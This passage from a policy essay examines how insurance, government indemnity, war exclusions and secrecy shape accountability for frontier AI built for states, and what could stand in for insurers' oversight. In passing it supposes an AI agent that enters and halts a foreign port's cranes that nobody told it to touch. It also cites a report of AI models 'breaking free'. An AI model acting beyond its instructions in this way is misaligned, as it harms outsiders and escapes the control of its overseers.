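| Inspection | Some testing before the policy starts | Very limited for classified work | Internal checks | Outside evaluators with security clearance |
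| Pooled incident data | Little so far | Little, especially if secret | Depends on other agencies sharing | Compulsory reporting |
| Claims investigation | By the insurer and its lawyers | The state can take control | The state investigates itself | An independent accident board |

No American law requires frontier developers to have insurance, so an insurer can't stop them from working by refusing to cover them. But a contractor afraid of losing its own money may refuse to work. In 2022, contractors asked the Navy to indemnify them for missiles carried on Virginia-class submarines. According to GAO, they declined to order parts with long delivery times while they negotiated. An indemnity largely removes this financial reason to stop.

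NASA found a way to keep insurers involved. All six main contractors on its Space Launch System and Orion spacecraft used the same small group of insurers, who at first wanted to withdraw because one accident could trigger every contractor's policy. NASA, the contractors and the insurers agreed on a single policy for everyone, and NASA indemnified losses above the policy limit. A ministry that buys AI from several developers could do the same. Insurers would then still have a reason to inspect, at least for losses up to the limit.

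Governments may also want an AI system that rarely refuses instructions. GSA's March draft would have barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies, but the June version dropped this rule (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract doesn't contain that phrase (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). An army has legitimate reasons to discuss weapons, so fewer refusals don't always mean less safety. But an insurer that required stricter safeguards could end up opposing its client's largest customer.

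The price of insurance has little effect on frontier developers today, and a government contract can weaken that effect further. When the government reimburses a contractor's costs, it may pay for insurance it has required or approved. Insurers told GAO they generally consider government work less risky because the law protects contractors from some claims. The premium can therefore be lower even when the danger to outsiders is the same.

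Insurers don't seem to impose very demanding conditions on AI yet. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their clients' AI risk management adequate, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature controls on autonomous agents. A government can write stricter terms. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to report any weakening of safeguards within seven days, and would have let agencies test systems at any time and suspend their use. Officials can impose such terms without having money at stake, but they can also waive them when they want the system badly enough.

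Inspection is hardest for classified work. Insurers told GAO that they don't expect to cover such work because they can't see enough to judge the risk or investigate a claim. Many operate in several countries and don't want to seek American security clearances. Even for unclassified work, an insurer with a small share of the risk has little reason to send its own engineers, and one policy that auditors examined divided the risk into shares as small as 2%.

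In December 2025, Congress responded to this lack of cover by moving some of the loss to the state. Under the U.S. Code section *Assumption of Uninsurable Risk on Certain Contracts*, a contractor making a classified product at a fixed price no longer has to bear the loss of unfinished work if secrecy prevents it from using insurance. The contractor still pays for poor workmanship and its managers' misconduct. The law doesn't cover harm to outsiders, and Congress didn't add an inspection requirement to replace the insurer's. The Pentagon has a team of insurance specialists, but GAO found that the Navy, which received most of the indemnity requests, didn't use it.

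A state might get better incident data, because it can order people to report. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for the Pentagon to collect and analyse reports of AI failures. GSA's draft would have required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours, but it used a legal definition of an incident that mainly covers threats to data and computer systems, so a model that gave a patient dangerous advice might not count. Trout and colleagues recommend an anonymous database at a federal standards agency, modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation hazards. Neither database would help other developers much if the government classified the important cases.

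After an accident, a government that has indemnified a contractor can take over the legal defence and demand the contractor's papers. It has reason both to learn what went wrong and to hide it. In 1948, an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians sued and asked for the accident report, but in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim that releasing it would endanger military secrets. When relatives finally read the report decades later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and no details of the secret equipment.

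### When a war ends the insurer's interest

War can remove an insurer's reason to care about a system's safety long before a government takes over the company. GAO found that insurers limit or withhold cover when a military uses a product in hostile action. The standard American general liability form excludes injury and damage, "however caused", arising from war, including undeclared and civil war, or from "warlike action by a military force", including defence against an expected attack. If the fuel agent stopped the port's cranes while helping an army prepare for an invasion, the vendor's insurer would have a strong argument for refusing to pay.

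Courts have read some older exclusions narrowly. In 2017, malware that the US government attributed to the Russian military damaged thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's property insurers argued that an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023 because the attack had reached Merck through ordinary accounting software rather than a military operation.

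Newer cyber exclusions are more specific. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks. Model clauses from 2021 define a cyber operation as "the use of a computer system by or on behalf of a state" to do certain kinds of damage. The strictest clause excludes all such operations, even in peacetime. It is unclear whether an agent acts for a state when it enters a port that nobody told it to touch. The vendor could argue that the intrusion was an ordinary software failure, and the insurer could point out that the agent was working for a ministry.

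These exclusions leave the rest of the policy in force. During a war, an insurer might still pay if the vendor's shopping chatbot injured a customer, so it would have a reason to check the commercial product. By contrast, standard London war insurance for ships ends automatically "upon the outbreak of war (whether there be a declaration of war or not)" between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China. It also ends if a government requisitions the ship. No published AI policy appears to contain a similar clause, but even an ordinary exclusion would remove the insurer's interest in military systems when armies were under the most pressure to use them quickly.

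### How much a state loses without insurers

A private developer's insurers, lenders and investors can all lose money in an accident, and they can object without a minister's permission. In a state laboratory, everyone in a position to object may work for the same government. The submarine contractors show how a company can hold back when it fears a loss. Insurance for AI may become more important if policy limits rise into the billions, but a state takeover would prevent that for the most dangerous systems.

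People abroad lose even more legal recourse when a state runs the programme. If the stopped port were in another country, its businesses could try to sue a private vendor there. But courts often can't hear claims about a foreign state's military decisions, and the Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't cover injuries suffered abroad. The Foreign Claims Act lets the American military pay for some non-combat harm in other countries, but officials decide whether to pay.

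States can agree to accept liability for damage they cause, as they did for space objects in a 1972 treaty, but no similar treaty covers AI. Under the 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

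The opposing argument is that a state takeover of a frontier developer would remove very little pressure from insurers. Existing policies cover only a small part of a catastrophe, and insurers can't see most classified work. A state also bears losses that a company can ignore. If an accident costs a country's residents $100 billion in income, and the government normally collects 30% of income in tax, the treasury loses $30 billion before paying for compensation, hospitals and emergency services. A company with $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion. A government can also order every laboratory in the country to halt, while an insurer can only withdraw cover from its own clients, who may carry on without it.

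The second argument is more convincing about insurance as it exists today. But a takeover would also remove pressure from shareholders and ordinary lawsuits, and that pressure probably matters more to a developer with billions of dollars than a $50 million policy does. The state's larger losses make up for this only if they affect the people running the programme. A laboratory director may lose nothing when tax revenue falls, like the agency in the earlier example whose claims were paid by a central fund. Ministers have more reason to care because voters can punish them, but foreigners can't vote. If half the harm falls abroad, a government that considers only its own residents will ignore half the benefit of a precaution.

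The power to order a halt is valuable whichever argument is right, but ministers who started a programme to beat a rival state may be the least likely to use it.

### Substitutes under secrecy and rivalry

A government could charge an AI programme each year for the risk it creates. The Pentagon expects to commit more than $1.3 billion to Genesis in the next fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. If that work had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident, the charge would be $200 million, or about 15% of the budget, which is enough for officials to notice. Zhang describes how Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has already had to answer reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

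Like Trout's proposed fee for AI developers, the charge would depend heavily on a disputed probability, and secrecy would leave even fewer people able to check it. Lawmakers who feared falling behind rivals could also cancel the charge's effect entirely by adding $200 million a year to the programme's budget to cover it.

Military research contracts can already put some financial pressure on a programme after an accident. The U.S. Code's *Research and Development Contracts* lets the government use uncommitted research money to pay an indemnified contractor's claims. But Congress can also provide new money, so a large accident might cost the programme nothing.

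The closest substitute for an insurer's refusal to provide cover would be an independent body with the power to stop work. Secrecy need not prevent this, since the officials who supervise the Navy's reactors have the necessary clearances. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, also has cleared staff who inspect the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, but it can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject.

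The Pentagon's new body for advanced AI looks less independent. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe it as a steering committee of senior officials, which Congress created in its fiscal 2026 defence law to develop policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. These officials may understand the dangers well, but they are also responsible for the military's progress. If intelligence suggested a rival was about to deploy a similar system, they would have to decide whether to delay their own. A director with a fixed term and no responsibility for the schedule could delay it more easily, but a president and legislature determined to win could still change the law.

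Penalties work best when the state indemnifies a private contractor, because the contractor has fees and future business to lose. In the missile negotiations, the Navy worried that the usual indemnity was too generous to contractors that behaved badly. It persuaded three of the four contractors to accept stricter terms, which mainly denied indemnity for deliberate misconduct by officials lower in the company. Air Force lawyers told GAO that excluding misconduct by junior staff could leave contractors facing the ruinous losses that indemnity is supposed to prevent.

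The Navy accepted a compromise for the fourth contractor. If the company's operating officials deliberately caused an accident that its insurance didn't fully cover, the company would pay the first $1 million and anything above $1 billion, and the Navy would pay the rest. The contractor would owe $1 million whether the accident cost $10 million or $900 million. A larger deductible would give an AI contractor more reason to prevent medium-sized accidents, though the contractor might demand a higher fee.

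Secrecy can make penalties hard to enforce. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could recover money from the other on claims that courts couldn't examine without exposing state secrets. Rivalry between countries also strengthens the contractor's position, because a government that depends on four frontier developers may not want to ban one while another country is catching up. Fines make even less sense for a state laboratory, since the government would be paying itself.

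Outside evaluators could take over an insurer's inspections. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs a voluntary US testing scheme for AI models, and OpenAI has supported compulsory annual audits by independent firms (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). American intelligence agencies must evaluate the safety of AI they buy or build, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The NSA has the clearances and technical staff to examine a secret programme, but it belongs to the Defense Department, so it would not be an outside evaluator of the Pentagon's own systems.

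The public may have no way to judge such evaluations. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the government and AI companies were developing secret safety measures. Officials have good reason to hide a weakness that an enemy could exploit, but secrecy can also hide a test that the system failed. A government could let cleared evaluators report directly to a legislative committee, which would give people outside the programme a chance to object.

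Foreign evaluators could be more independent, but a state is unlikely to let a rival's evaluators examine its best models. At a conference on military AI in November 2026, OpenAI's Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, urged American negotiators to consider what information China would give in return for theirs. If neither country can inspect the other's programme, each may assume that the other is moving faster than it is and press its own evaluators to finish sooner.
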